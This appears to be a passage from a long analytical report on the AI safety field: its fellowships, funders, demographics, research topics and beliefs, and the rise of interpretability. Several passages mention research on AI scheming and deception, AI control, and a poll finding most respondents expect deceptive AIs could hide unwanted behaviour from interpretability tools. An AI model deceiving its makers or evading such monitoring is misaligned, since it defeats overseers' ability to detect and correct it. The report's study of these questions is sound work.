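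Getting into MATS has become much harder. Kidd says it accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3 percent in summer 2025. It accepted every mentor who applied in 2022, but only 27 percent of those who applied for the winter 2026 round. The programme is expensive, and MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists two donations from Coefficient Giving in 2025 totalling $15.5 million.

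### Copies and cousins

Five other programmes show how far the format has spread. The stipends in pounds are for the whole programme.

| Programme | Length | Place | Guidance | Stipend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10–12 weeks | Berkeley and London | Mentor and research manager | $5,000 a month |
| Astra | 5 months | Berkeley | Mentor and research management | $8,400 a month |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | London | One supervisor for a team of 3–4 | £15,000 |
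| Pivotal | 9 weeks | London | Mentor and research manager | £6,000–£8,000 |
| ERA | 10 weeks | Cambridge | Mentor and research management | £10,000 |
| SPAR | 3 months, part-time | Remote | Mentor | None |

The details for Astra come from Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, and Pivotal's stipend comes from Pivotal Research's *AI Safety Research Fellow / Senior Research Fellow*. Pivotal also offers its best fellows extensions of up to six months, and ERA offers its best fellows extensions of at least six months.

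Open Philanthropy, the main funder, supports several of these programmes. It gave ERA $2.3 million in 2025, in addition to its grant to the office that LASR Labs and Pivotal share. Its staff also do some of the teaching. Of the 34 people whom Constellation lists as Astra's mentors in strategy and governance, 13 work at Coefficient Giving, including Max Nadeau, the former Redwood intern.

ERA, Pivotal and MATS seem to have inherited their format from the same circle of student organisers, so not all of these fellowships are copies of MATS. ERA began as the fellowship of the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI), which dates from April 2021. Pivotal began as the Swiss initiative, CHERI, and MATS came out of SERI at Stanford. The groups almost certainly knew about one another, because they chose such similar names. When ERA dropped its old name, it explained that people could not keep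 CHERI, CERI, SERI, BERI and LERI apart.

Some of the resemblance came later. Pivotal used to select its fellows first and then find them mentors. In 2025 it began asking candidates to apply to named mentors, as MATS does. Pivotal Research's *Applications open* (2025) says the change would give projects a clear scope from the start, and does not credit MATS with the idea. Pivotal may have borrowed it, or may have faced a problem that MATS had already solved.

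LASR Labs names MATS, Pivotal and ERA as similar programmes but deliberately differs from them. Its fellows work in small teams, each of which must produce an academic paper. They spend the first week judging possible projects, because LASR Labs thinks the choice of question often matters more than how well it is carried out. SPAR is remote and unpaid, so it could offer more than 130 projects in spring 2026, and its mentors can give as little as two hours a week.

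SPAR looks for mentors with the research experience of "a late PhD student or a MATS scholar". MATS, a three-month fellowship that began as a trial with five participants, has become a benchmark for other programmes. People also carry the format between programmes. An analyst who reviewed 647 profiles of participants and alumni from nine fellowships found that 139 people, or 21.5 percent, had done at least one other fellowship.

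### A course that anyone could run

Student groups could copy a reading list more easily than a fellowship. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, designed the list for AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course that effective altruists in Cambridge ran online from 2021. Because the list was public, groups at other universities could use it with their own discussion leaders. The Cambridge organisers later founded BlueDot Impact.

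A reading group can start with a room, a syllabus and somebody who has already done the reading, without stipends, visas or senior researchers. Each round also produces people who can lead the next one, which makes the course unusually close to the urn model. Outside money has since sped up the spread. Kairos, which runs SPAR, says its fellowship for student organisers is helping the network of university AI safety groups grow from a few dozen to nearly 100, with more than $1.4 million in funding.

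The courses have become the first step in a sequence of programmes. The *Roadmap* guide advises newcomers to start with two BlueDot courses of five and six days, and suggests that the certificates will help with later applications. The next step is ARENA, a month of technical training whose materials are free online. Many fellowship mentors assume their fellows already know this material. The guide then suggests unpaid fellowships such as SPAR, which accepted about 20 percent of those who applied to several projects, and finally paid fellowships. A former MATS employee commented that even they had not seen the sequence so clearly. It apparently developed piecemeal, as each programme came to rely on what the earlier ones taught.

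A common syllabus saves mentors from explaining the basics to every newcomer. It also gives thousands of people the same first account of the problem, so they all miss whatever the reading list omits. Local organisers can change the list, but a student running their first course has little reason to think they know better than the researcher who chose the readings.

### Requirement, imitation or training?

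Each part of the template fits at least one of the three ways organisations become alike (dependence, imitation and shared training), but each can also be explained without an early network.

| Part | Likeliest route | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher as founder | Shared training | Research is the product |
| Seed grant | Dependence | Hardly anyone else would pay |
| Legal host | Dependence | New groups lack charitable status |
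| Berkeley or London | Imitation | Mentors and employers are there |
| Theory of change | Dependence and shared training | It is a sensible way to plan |
| Forum posts | Shared training | They reach recruits quickly and cost nothing |
| Mentored fellowship | Imitation | Apprenticeship is how most sciences train people |
| Reading course | Imitation and shared training | A free syllabus saves work |

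Dependence is clearest for the legal host, since a foundation needs a recipient that can lawfully accept its grant. But any charitable donor would have faced much the same problem, so the need for a host is weak evidence about this particular network compared with the choice of BERI over another host.

It is nearly impossible to tell whether new organisations adopted the theory of change because they depended on funders or because their founders had been trained to reason that way. Effective altruists learn to argue from a problem to an intervention long before they meet a grantmaker, and grantmakers have little but the argument to judge. The best evidence would be founders' plans from before they had spoken to any funder, compared with the applications they eventually sent.

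AI companies offer a better test of dependence because they do not need a philanthropist's money. Anthropic and OpenAI have both started safety fellowships, and the *Roadmap* guide puts Anthropic's acceptance rate in autumn 2025 at no more than 1.6 percent. A funder's requirements cannot explain why these companies adopted the format. They may have picked it up through personal contact, since both run their programmes with Constellation. They may equally have noticed that a fellowship lets an employer watch somebody work for several months before offering a job.

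### Why copying makes sense

Founders have good reasons to copy. A new fellowship that follows an established format can borrow its timetable, application questions and job descriptions, and applicants know what they are applying for. A funder can compare its costs and results with those of older programmes, which would not be possible with an entirely new format. A later programme can also correct an earlier one's faults. In 2022 ERA's predecessor received 650 applications for 24 places, and a reader complained that people had spent hours on long forms without getting any feedback. ERA's organisers replied that the form was meant to help applicants think through their ideas. Pivotal has since cut its main form to under an hour for most people, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor.

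It is less clear how well the format has been tested. MATS reports that about 80 percent of its alumni work in AI safety or security, LASR Labs reports 90 percent, and Constellation reports over 80 percent for Astra's first cohort. These figures are impressive, but MATS and Pivotal now reject more than nine in ten applicants, and many of the people they choose might have found such jobs anyway. A fair test would compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. One grantmaker, responding to the analysis of fellowship alumni, called such programmes "a bit puzzling" to evaluate, which somewhat weakens the claim that funders can easily judge them.

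Copying also spreads mistakes. A critic of the field's training pipeline cites the social scientist Scott Page's theorem that the squared error of a group's average guess equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses. Suppose the right answer is 10. If two people guess 6 and 14, each has a squared error of 16, but their average guess is exactly right. If both guess 14, averaging does not help. This is only an analogy, because organisations do not pool their work so neatly, but it explains why a donor might fund a group that seems no better than the existing ones if it is likely to make different mistakes.

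### Hobbhahn's case for more organisations

In 2023, soon after founding Apollo, Hobbhahn argued that AI safety needed many more organisations. He thought Apollo's job applicants alone could probably staff a handful of new groups. He guessed that the field had 2 to 20 times as many suitable people as positions, depending on whether one counted only those who could contribute within a month or also those who might need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He admitted that he had no solid method for this estimate and that, as a new founder, he was biased.

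Hobbhahn thought the field would lose little even if more than half of the new organisations failed, because many of their employees would otherwise have done no safety work or joined teams making AI more capable. He estimated that at most 500 people then worked full time on alignment, compared with 130,000 on the Manhattan Project and 400,000 on the Apollo programme. If alignment was about as hard, he argued, the field had to grow roughly a thousandfold. He wanted it to grow tenfold every two years and doubted that existing employers could expand that fast.

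Critics had told him that the field lacked good research agendas, not organisations. He answered that a new group did not need an original agenda. It could spend a year or so replicating other people's work, extending their agendas or taking on projects that older organisations wanted to hand over, and develop its own ideas later. This was in effect an open recommendation to learn by copying. To make it easier, he proposed a "starter package" of $250,000 to $500,000 for five people for six months. He also recommended MATS for finding colleagues and trying out a team, and listed charities that could act as legal hosts.

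Others worried that new groups would lack mentors or would speed up AI. Hobbhahn replied that people learn to mentor by doing it, and that a group with less than about $50 million could not train models near the frontier. His claim that little is lost when a group fails is less convincing, because each attempt used the scarce time of grantmakers and experienced advisers. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy replied that the foundation wanted to spend more on AI safety, but that someone who started an organisation after reading his post would not necessarily find it easy to get funding.

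Many people did start organisations soon afterwards. The 2026 dataset of the field's history lists 24 foundings in 2024, more than in any other year, and 7 in 2025. Its compiler warns that they searched recent years far more thoroughly than the first decade, so part of the rise reflects the search. The fall after 2024 is also doubtful, because the dataset's total of 31 foundings from 2024 to mid-2026 leaves none for the first half of 2026. Many of the 2024 entries are specialist groups of one to five people in areas such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The count does not show how many of the new organisations followed the template.

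### Kidd's argument and his critics

In a 2025 post, Kidd made a related complaint that the field undervalues people who start and build organisations. He reported that MATS applications were growing 1.8-fold a year from would-be fellows and 2.2-fold from would-be mentors, while "deployed research talent" was growing only 1.25-fold. At those rates, fellow applications would rise almost sixfold in three years, while the number of deployed researchers would not quite double.

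Kidd discusses a field that grows 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. At 25% a year, it would grow about sixfold in that time. Growing tenfold would take 33% a year, which is not much faster, but growing a hundredfold would take 78% a year, about the rate at which MATS's applications were rising.

In a post he described as "hot takes", Kidd blames several things for the shortage of founders. Effective altruism and the rationalist community began among academics and technical workers, who admired original thinking more than management. 80,000 Hours rarely interviews founders outside research. Some grantmakers have deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations, and an influential 2022 memo warned that a mass movement would dilute the field's quality. Kidd wants funders to invite proposals for new organisations and give examples of ones they would like to see.

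His growth figures do not show that founders are the bottleneck, because the same gap would appear if paid jobs were scarce or if the extra applications came mostly from weaker candidates. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, made a version of the second point. He argued that a field with more money and status attracts people who learn to look like good candidates, which makes everyone harder to judge. He thought it obvious that the typical MATS participant had got worse over the last few cohorts, and claimed that half the participants could not explain why AI might threaten human existence.

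Kidd called the last claim incorrect and said that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had all risen. Habryka replied that mentors' ratings had naturally gone up because the mentors now mostly wanted machine-learning skill. Kidd largely agreed but saw this as an improvement. Somebody who had attended both the fourth and eighth rounds thought quality had slipped slightly, though the fourth had also had more very weak participants. Kidd and Habryka were largely measuring different things, and we can't tell from MATS's numbers which matters more.

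Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and MATS mentor, objected to encouraging inexperienced founders. He struggled to think of a successful AI safety organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder, and expected most attempts to start interpretability groups to fail. Kidd agreed that strong researchers should lead research organisations, but thought founders of advocacy, training and product companies could learn on the job. He also thought many small ventures would fail in a healthy field.

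Another commenter objected to the duplication, arguing that good founders look for something everybody else has neglected and that "you don't start the 5th evals company or the 4th interp lab". The commenter thought incubators, pitches and rounds of feedback would only teach founders what the field already believed. Kidd replied that only three or four decent-sized organisations were testing AI models for dangerous abilities, which left plenty of room to specialise in biology, hacking or manipulation. He said he would not mind a second Apollo, METR or MATS, and thought the competition might do some good.

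That is a reasonable defence of having several testing organisations, since one can catch what another misses, but it is weaker if they all answer to the same people. Another critic pointed out that an ordinary start-up learns from its customers, while an AI safety nonprofit learns mainly from funders, AI companies and its reputation in the Bay Area. A founder who wanted to grow quickly would need Open Philanthropy's money, because nobody else would pay for it, and would tend to choose work that the foundation and the companies already liked. Kidd thought this a fair concern. He said MATS picks some mentors for their differences, puts people with differing views on the committee that selects them, and requires everyone to declare conflicts of interest. He expects the problem to shrink as the field grows, but growth will reduce it only if some new founders can get money and advice elsewhere.

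## How alike are the organisations and the people in them?

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson called AI safety a "near-monoculture". They could have meant that the field's members have similar backgrounds, live in the same few places, study the same topics by the same methods, or hold the same beliefs. A field can be uniform in one of these ways without being uniform in the others. The people in AI safety seem to be much more alike than their opinions are.

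Lazar and Nelson were not trying to dismiss the field. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the scholars who have tried to map and close the gap between AI safety and AI ethics.

The news outlet Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, made a similar charge in 2025. It argued that funders and researchers who live and work in the same handful of buildings can mistake groupthink for truth, and that a few ideas can then dominate the field's priorities. Some of its examples concern publishing. The AI Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits people whom existing members trust, and working as an alignment researcher is not enough to qualify. David Krueger, the Montreal professor, had asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual machine-learning venues. They tended to say that everyone they wanted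 to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write papers for those venues, or that they were too busy.

The outlet deserves credit for criticising its own funder's social circle. But the article relies on interviews and examples, so it can't show whether these people are more alike than the members of any other small research field. Showing that takes surveys and counts, and most of those have problems with their samples.

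### People and places

The most direct survey of the movement's researchers is *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), which covered about 125 people who worked on technical alignment. Nearly all of them were recruited through LessWrong, so the sample mostly comes from the part of the movement that reads that site. For each eligible reply, the researchers gave $40 to AI safety organisations. Of the respondents, 84 percent were men and most were under 30. About 55 percent called themselves progressive to some extent, and four people called themselves conservative. They worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research, METR, MATS and many other places, and 18 percent said they helped to lead an alignment organisation.

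An open survey of 2,078 effective altruists in the same year found a milder version of the same pattern. Of the respondents, 69 percent were men and 75 percent were white, and the median age was 31. About 70 percent leaned left and 4.5 percent leaned right. Almost 30 percent of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. Recent joiners were more likely to be women and less likely to be white than early joiners, but this could be because women and non-white members leave sooner.

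Neither survey compared its respondents with other machine-learning researchers. Engineering is mostly male and universities have few conservatives, so a field that recruited from both would look much like this even if no early network had shaped it.

Location is harder to measure. All five of the in-person fellowships described earlier have a base in Berkeley, London or Cambridge, and Transformer reports a high concentration of researchers in London and the Bay Area. The wider community around the movement may be spreading out a little. In repeated surveys of effective altruists, the Bay Area's share has fallen from its early level, London's has stayed high and Washington's has mostly risen. Researchers outside the network also cluster in rich countries. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers, mostly academics they found through a conference, and 91 percent lived in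 North America or Europe.

### Topics and methods

Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (2026) is the largest count of research topics. It covers 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Silva and Oduro used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, and identified 2,182 papers on safety and 4,226 on ethics. Safety papers grew from 0.5 percent of all accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers.

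Three of the 19 safety subfields made up 72 percent of the safety papers: interpretability (761 papers), red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses (422), and alignment training (398). The three largest of the 20 ethics subfields, which cover privacy, fair allocation and social bias, made up 60 percent of the ethics papers. Safety research is more concentrated than ethics research, but not by a huge margin, and both figures depend on how finely one divides the subject.

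The two fields differ much more in their methods. A paper could count towards several rows of this table.

| What the papers relied on | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| A model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

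The labels are rough, but accurate enough to show a gap as wide as the one between 1.1 and 10.5 percent. A second language model repeated the sorting, and one of the researchers checked the labels on which the two models disagreed. The researcher sided with the first model in 73 percent of those cases.

A bigger problem is that these papers include every conference paper that fit a definition of safety, whoever wrote it, so they are not a sample of the AI safety movement. Four of the movement's favourite topics are scheming and deception, dangerous abilities, biological risk, and AI control, which means safeguards that should work even if a model has bad aims. Together they accounted for 28 of the 2,182 papers, or 1.3 percent. Apollo and METR were built around two of these topics. Probably the movement publishes elsewhere and its favourite topics are also a small part of safety research.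 The 72 percent therefore mainly describes the academic mainstream that has grown up under the name "AI safety".

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They selected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences, then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of them. They found that 83.1 percent of co-authorship ties were between people in the same field. If two groups of equal size chose co-authors at random, about 50 percent of ties would fall within a group. Five percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two fields.

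In the same data, about 51 percent of the mapped authors had published work matching both the safety keywords and the ethics keywords, which is some evidence against the idea of two closed camps. The study leaves out preprints, so it too describes conference research and not the movement. It also doesn't compare safety and ethics with other neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and language processing, which might be just as separate.

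*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) comes closer to the movement itself, because its 1,780 safety papers include preprints from 35 prominent safety laboratories and individual researchers. It compares them with 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and classed 95.4 percent as "disengagement", which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe as a deliberate refusal to engage. That description is too strong, because any paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest score, and a paper about a better training method has little reason to mention it. Of the 163 papers that engaged, 59 tried to connect the two fields and 32 attacked the other side, with ethics papers more likely to attack. Researchers in both fields worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak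 governance.

Some of the similarity in methods comes from cost. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, technical researchers valued studies of people less than other respondents did, and collaborated less across disciplines. But people from every discipline wanted more evidence about how AI affects its users, and their most common obstacles were a lack of time, money and participants. A benchmark is cheaper than a trial with human subjects, which matters to a young organisation with a six-month grant.

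### What do they believe?

Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and found less agreement than he had expected. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, published the results as *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024). Seven of the experts thought the first human-level AI would resemble the language models of the time, while four leaned towards something quite different. Seven accepted, at least in part, the standard story in which an AI with the wrong goals seizes control, and two rejected it. Seven thought regulation was important, and two were unenthusiastic about it.

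The interviewees also criticised their own field. Nine said it relied too heavily on abstract arguments, eight called it too insular, and four thought its members did not think enough for themselves. One interviewee, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many people were "deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring". Concern about safety had helped to create OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and five interviewees thought it was probably bad that these companies existed.

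McLean chose interviewees partly for their diversity of opinion, so he was bound to find disagreement. He did not ask everyone about every topic, so his counts are minimums. Nobody from MIRI was available, and everyone he approached already took the idea of an existential threat from AI seriously. The interviews show that senior people disagree about a lot, but they don't show how common each view is.

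Berg and colleagues asked respondents what they believed and what they thought the rest of the community believed. Most favoured interpretability and evaluations, which test what a model can or will do, and they were least keen on theoretical work. In general they thought that alignment research was not on track and left too many possible approaches unexplored. They guessed one another's research preferences well, but they wrongly thought that most of the community expected artificial general intelligence within five years and that most saw safety work and progress in AI capabilities as incompatible.

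Opinions still varied widely in February 2026, when 59 people due to attend a summit for leaders in the field answered a survey. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with a median of 25 percent. The year by which they gave artificial general intelligence an even chance of arriving ranged from 2027 to 2045. When asked where more effort should go, 73 percent chose the danger of people using AI to take power. Respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger of a misaligned AI taking over, the concern that had started the movement.

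One critic called the exercise an echo chamber because the organisers had invited people who partly shared a set of ideas, given them memos that stressed the danger of human takeover, and then polled them. An organiser replied that attendees had voted those memos up themselves, and that many had probably answered before reading them. The shift may still be real, but the survey cannot separate what people already believed from what they picked up from the memos.

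The leaders' views look more alike when compared with outside opinion. McLean cites a survey of 2,704 machine-learning researchers whose median estimate was a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, for instance by causing human extinction. The summit's median was five times as high. The two questions differ in wording and date, and people who think the risk is small rarely choose careers in preventing it. Still, "near-monoculture" is a fairer description of the movement's premise that AI might be catastrophic than of the conclusions it draws from that premise.

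### Why did mechanistic interpretability become so popular?

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as the attempt to explain how a neural network works by finding the internal causes of its behaviour. A researcher picks out a part of the network that seems to do a particular job, changes it and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. One well-known discovery is the "induction head", a component that helps a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. If "Ms Okafor" appears early on, an induction head makes "Okafor" a likelier guess after the next "Ms".

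Researchers had studied the insides of neural networks for several years before the term "mechanistic interpretability" existed. According to a timeline by Wiegreffe (2024), Chris Olah and his team first used it in March 2020, in a series of articles on the website Distill. The series moved to Anthropic in December 2021, and Anthropic published its report on induction heads in March 2022. Wiegreffe distinguishes four meanings of the term. The narrowest covers only causal explanations, and the widest includes nearly all research on understanding AI models. Some of the apparent boom is therefore older work under a newer name, and many of the 761 interpretability papers at the ten conferences may have little to do with Olah's programme.

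Company interest best explains the beginning. Olah's programme was based at Anthropic, a leading AI company whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept promoting it. In April 2025 he called for more work on interpretability and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He also pointed to uses that have little to do with catastrophe, such as scientific discovery and decisions that the law requires someone to explain, and Anthropic might profit from those. But Google DeepMind has similar commercial reasons to want the tools, and in March 2025 its researchers gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, their leading method, which tries to split a model's internal activity into features that people can recognise. According to Transformer, the company was pulling back from some of its other interpretability work later that year. Since two companies with similar incentives made different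 choices, their leaders' beliefs must matter too.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, also blames funders, attributing the surge of interest in interpretability to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of effort had given no insight into how AI behaves, because the approach rests on a flawed assumption. Hendrycks is an insider who started his organisation with one of the founders of MATS. Another attack, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, was posted on the movement's own forum by someone who had given a talk on the subject and struggled when asked what the point of it was.

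Academics who study language models complained instead that eager trainees ignored the mainstream conferences and so reinvented existing methods. Some academics joined them anyway. Wiegreffe and Naomi Saphra explained in a 2024 paper, quoted by Transformer, that students need advisers, "funders need grant recipients" and "there is free pizza".

That mechanism is plausible, but there is little direct evidence that funders created the demand. Researchers with different employers liked the work too. In McLean's interviews, interpretability was the most popular answer when people were asked which research would reduce the risk most, with six in favour and two against. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Apollo, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, MATS, Harvard and MIT, among others. One foundation could hardly have steered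 all of these, but it could still have raised the number of newcomers by paying for the fellowships where they learned the subject.

The results so far justify some of the enthusiasm for interpretability research. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a defence from Stanford, reports that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for language models, and that other findings improved image models and ways of steering a model from the inside. Most of these gains made AI work better but did not obviously make it safer.

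The main safety hope for interpretability is that it will catch a model that is deceiving its makers. Evan Hubinger, the first MATS mentor, told McLean that only interpretability could reliably rule out deception. Ajeya Cotra thought that testing a model's outward behaviour might achieve 85 percent of what was needed, while interpretability had made "no traction". In CaML's 2026 poll, *what is the alignment community thinking*, 84 percent of the forum users who voted agreed that deceptive AIs would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. A panel of 14 researchers was split, but it was an odd group to ask because about half of them worked mainly on animals, digital minds or extreme suffering.

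Anthropic's early lead and its leaders' convictions seem to have given interpretability its prestige, and training programmes then supplied it with people. Berg and colleagues suspect that the field also draws researchers because it offers visible and prestigious progress in the short term. Universities had already begun studying the insides of models and would very probably have continued without Olah's team. The work might have had another name, more conference papers and fewer newcomers who hoped to prevent a catastrophe.

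### When likeness does harm, and when it helps

Using the same methods is probably the most dangerous way for these organisations to be alike. Suppose five organisations test an AI model, and each has a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous behaviour. All five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases if their mistakes are independent, but one time in five if they all run the same test. If half of each organisation's misses come from a flaw in a shared method, all five will miss the behaviour at least 10 percent of the time, and adding more testers who use that method will not bring the rate below 10 percent.

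Researchers could guard against shared flaws by checking one another's work, which should be easy in a close-knit field. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers. None of them cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations openly. Ten papers and a single coder provide only weak evidence, but even a cautious reading puts the true share of papers with such checks below about 28 percent.

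Shared beliefs make the lack of checking worse. A research team quoted in Transformer compared studies of scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, with 1970s research on teaching language to apes. The ape researchers overestimated the animals' language abilities, partly because they wanted to find them. The team noted that most papers on scheming came from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. The team wanted stricter evidence because it took the danger seriously.

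People can also be misled by a consensus that doesn't exist. Someone who wrongly thinks all their colleagues expect human-level AI within five years may drop a slower project that those colleagues would have supported.

The narrow range of people in the field does harm mainly where outsiders can see a problem more easily than insiders. Silva and Oduro examined whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named a Black community. They concede that this is partly a result of their definitions, which classed most work on social bias as ethics rather than safety. But they also found papers showing that some tools used in safety work, including alignment training and toxic-language filters, work badly for speakers of African American English. Those papers counted as ethics research, which many people who build the tools may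 never see. Similarly, a movement with hardly any conservatives will find it harder to judge which arguments would persuade a conservative government.

Closeness also has advantages, especially speed. Colleagues who share an office and a vocabulary can pass on a warning the same day. By comparison, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world".

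Agreeing on which dangers to worry about also helps organisations work together. Most of the safety frameworks that leading AI companies have published focus on the same ones: weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control. Testers can therefore use similar tests at several companies, and outsiders can compare what the companies promise. The agreement also determines which harms companies don't have to test for. Most of these frameworks set no threshold for discrimination, however widespread, and Silva and Oduro name only NVIDIA's and Cohere's as exceptions.

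## Would the field look much the same without the early network?

People who feared advanced AI might have built much the same organisations even if they had never met. Three explanations for the similarity between these organisations do not depend on the early network, and each makes a testable prediction.

| Rival explanation | What should follow if it is enough |
|---|---|
| Only people who already feared advanced AI would fund or join the work | People with the same fear but no ties to the network build the same kinds of organisation |
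| Safety research needs powerful models, and companies own them | The field gathers around companies only once models become expensive, and work that needs no models happens elsewhere |
| Young fields are small and close-knit | Personal ties matter less as the field grows |

### Belief, computing power and youth

Belief does explain who joined. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) quotes a computer science professor who kept away from AI safety. He said that if he were a better person he might spend more time on it, but he would stop getting funding and could not support as many students. Few people would accept those losses unless they thought the danger was very great, so the early field was always going to consist mostly of believers.

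Belief explains much less about what they built. Elon Musk shared the fear, and he funded a round of research grants and then an AI company. PauseAI organises protests calling for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI. ControlAI, a campaign group, warns lawmakers directly about the risk of extinction. These people are as worried as the staff of Redwood or Apollo, but their organisations are very different.

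The network also created some of the belief. A graduate student told Taillandier and colleagues that he at first rejected the arguments for AI safety because they conflicted with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind because of population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with the value of future people, which effective altruists discuss a great deal. Comparing only people who share the belief would therefore hide some of the network's influence.

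A related explanation is that the field lacked able founders. Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, noted that people had started few alignment organisations "despite massive interest". He blamed a shortage of research leads, people who can decide for themselves which danger to work on and how. When one such person joined MIRI, it immediately hired five people despite a long hiring freeze. Redwood had shrunk partly because it could not find or train enough research managers. If Kidd is right, gatekeepers held back fewer founders than their critics suppose. But he also thought research leads develop fastest by absorbing an experienced mentor's way of thinking without deferring to it ("Download, but don't defer"), and most available mentors belonged to the network.

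The need for computing power explains the field's recent shape well but its early years poorly. One reader of *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd's 2025 post, thought that most of the field's best work already took place inside the leading AI companies. But Transformer points out that less than a decade ago, a university could easily afford the handful of graphics chips needed to train a language model. By 2018, when OpenAI made the breakthrough that led to GPT, the movement had had bases in Oxford and the Bay Area for more than ten years. Much of its early work was philosophy and mathematics, which people can do anywhere.

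Evan Hubinger has used a version of the computing argument to defend MIRI's long preference for theory, saying that there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. A reader of *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*, an article based on McLean's interviews, replied that some experiments could have come much sooner, and that FAR.AI's attacks on Go-playing programs could have followed shortly after the program Leela Zero was released in 2017. This is only one example, but it suggests that habit delayed some experiments that the available technology allowed.

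Computing power helps explain why training programmes now cluster in Berkeley and London, but not why so many of the field's organisations are small research nonprofits.

The early field was close-knit largely because it was young and small. By 80,000 Hours' count, about 40 people worked in AI safety in 2017. A group that size contains only 780 possible pairs, so its members could hardly avoid hiring and funding their friends. A field of 1,000 people contains nearly half a million pairs. Yet Kidd still describes a recommendation from a top researcher as the usual way for a founder to get a first grant. Many old professions also rely on references, so this is not peculiar to AI safety, but the field has kept the habit after outgrowing the size that made it unavoidable.

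### The decision not to build a mass movement

The early network's influence may be easiest to see in what its members decided not to do, and the largest such decision concerned the public. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd recalls the influential 2022 memo that argued against "mass movement building" because it would lower the field's quality. In these debates, the phrase referred more to recruiting quickly through courses and publicity than to street protests.

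The worry about dilution arises because newcomers learn a field's ideas from people who are already there. If nobody leaves, a field that grows by 25 percent a year has a fifth of its members in their first year, and one that doubles every year has half. Hobbhahn wanted tenfold growth every two years, which would raise the share to about two thirds, so most newcomers would be learning from other newcomers.

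Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, lists two further objections from critics of fast-growing programmes. The programmes might train more researchers than the field had jobs for, and some recruits might end up making AI more capable. The second has happened. Someone who helped MIRI recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020 wrote that their most obvious effect on any participant was to lead a person with no interest in AI safety to quit their job a few months later and do capabilities work at OpenAI. Kidd estimates that only about 2 percent of MATS alumni do such work at leading companies.

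It is hard to say how much the memo changed. In 2023 MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth, on the movement's forums and Slack workspaces, and on job boards such as 80,000 Hours', and most of its fellows came from AI safety and effective altruist circles. It was already trying to reach outsiders through Twitter and a popular YouTube channel, but it still wanted people motivated by reducing the risk. At the main funder, Claire Zabel (2022) wrote in March 2022, in *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, that her team aimed to enlarge the pool of people ready for such work, and she discussed paying for advertising. The memo probably strengthened a preference for careful selection that most of the network already had.

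That preference had a drawback. Kidd says the leading AI companies meanwhile grew two- to threefold a year, or 8- to 27-fold over three years, far faster than the number of working safety researchers.

### The inside game

Most of the movement's advocates took jobs in AI companies, governments and think tanks instead of campaigning. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this "inside game" with parts of President Biden's 2023 order on AI, the British AI Security Institute and some of the testing and transparency rules in the EU's AI Act. The Trump administration rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act. Insiders can win such rules quickly, but a new government loses few votes by scrapping a rule that most voters have never heard of.

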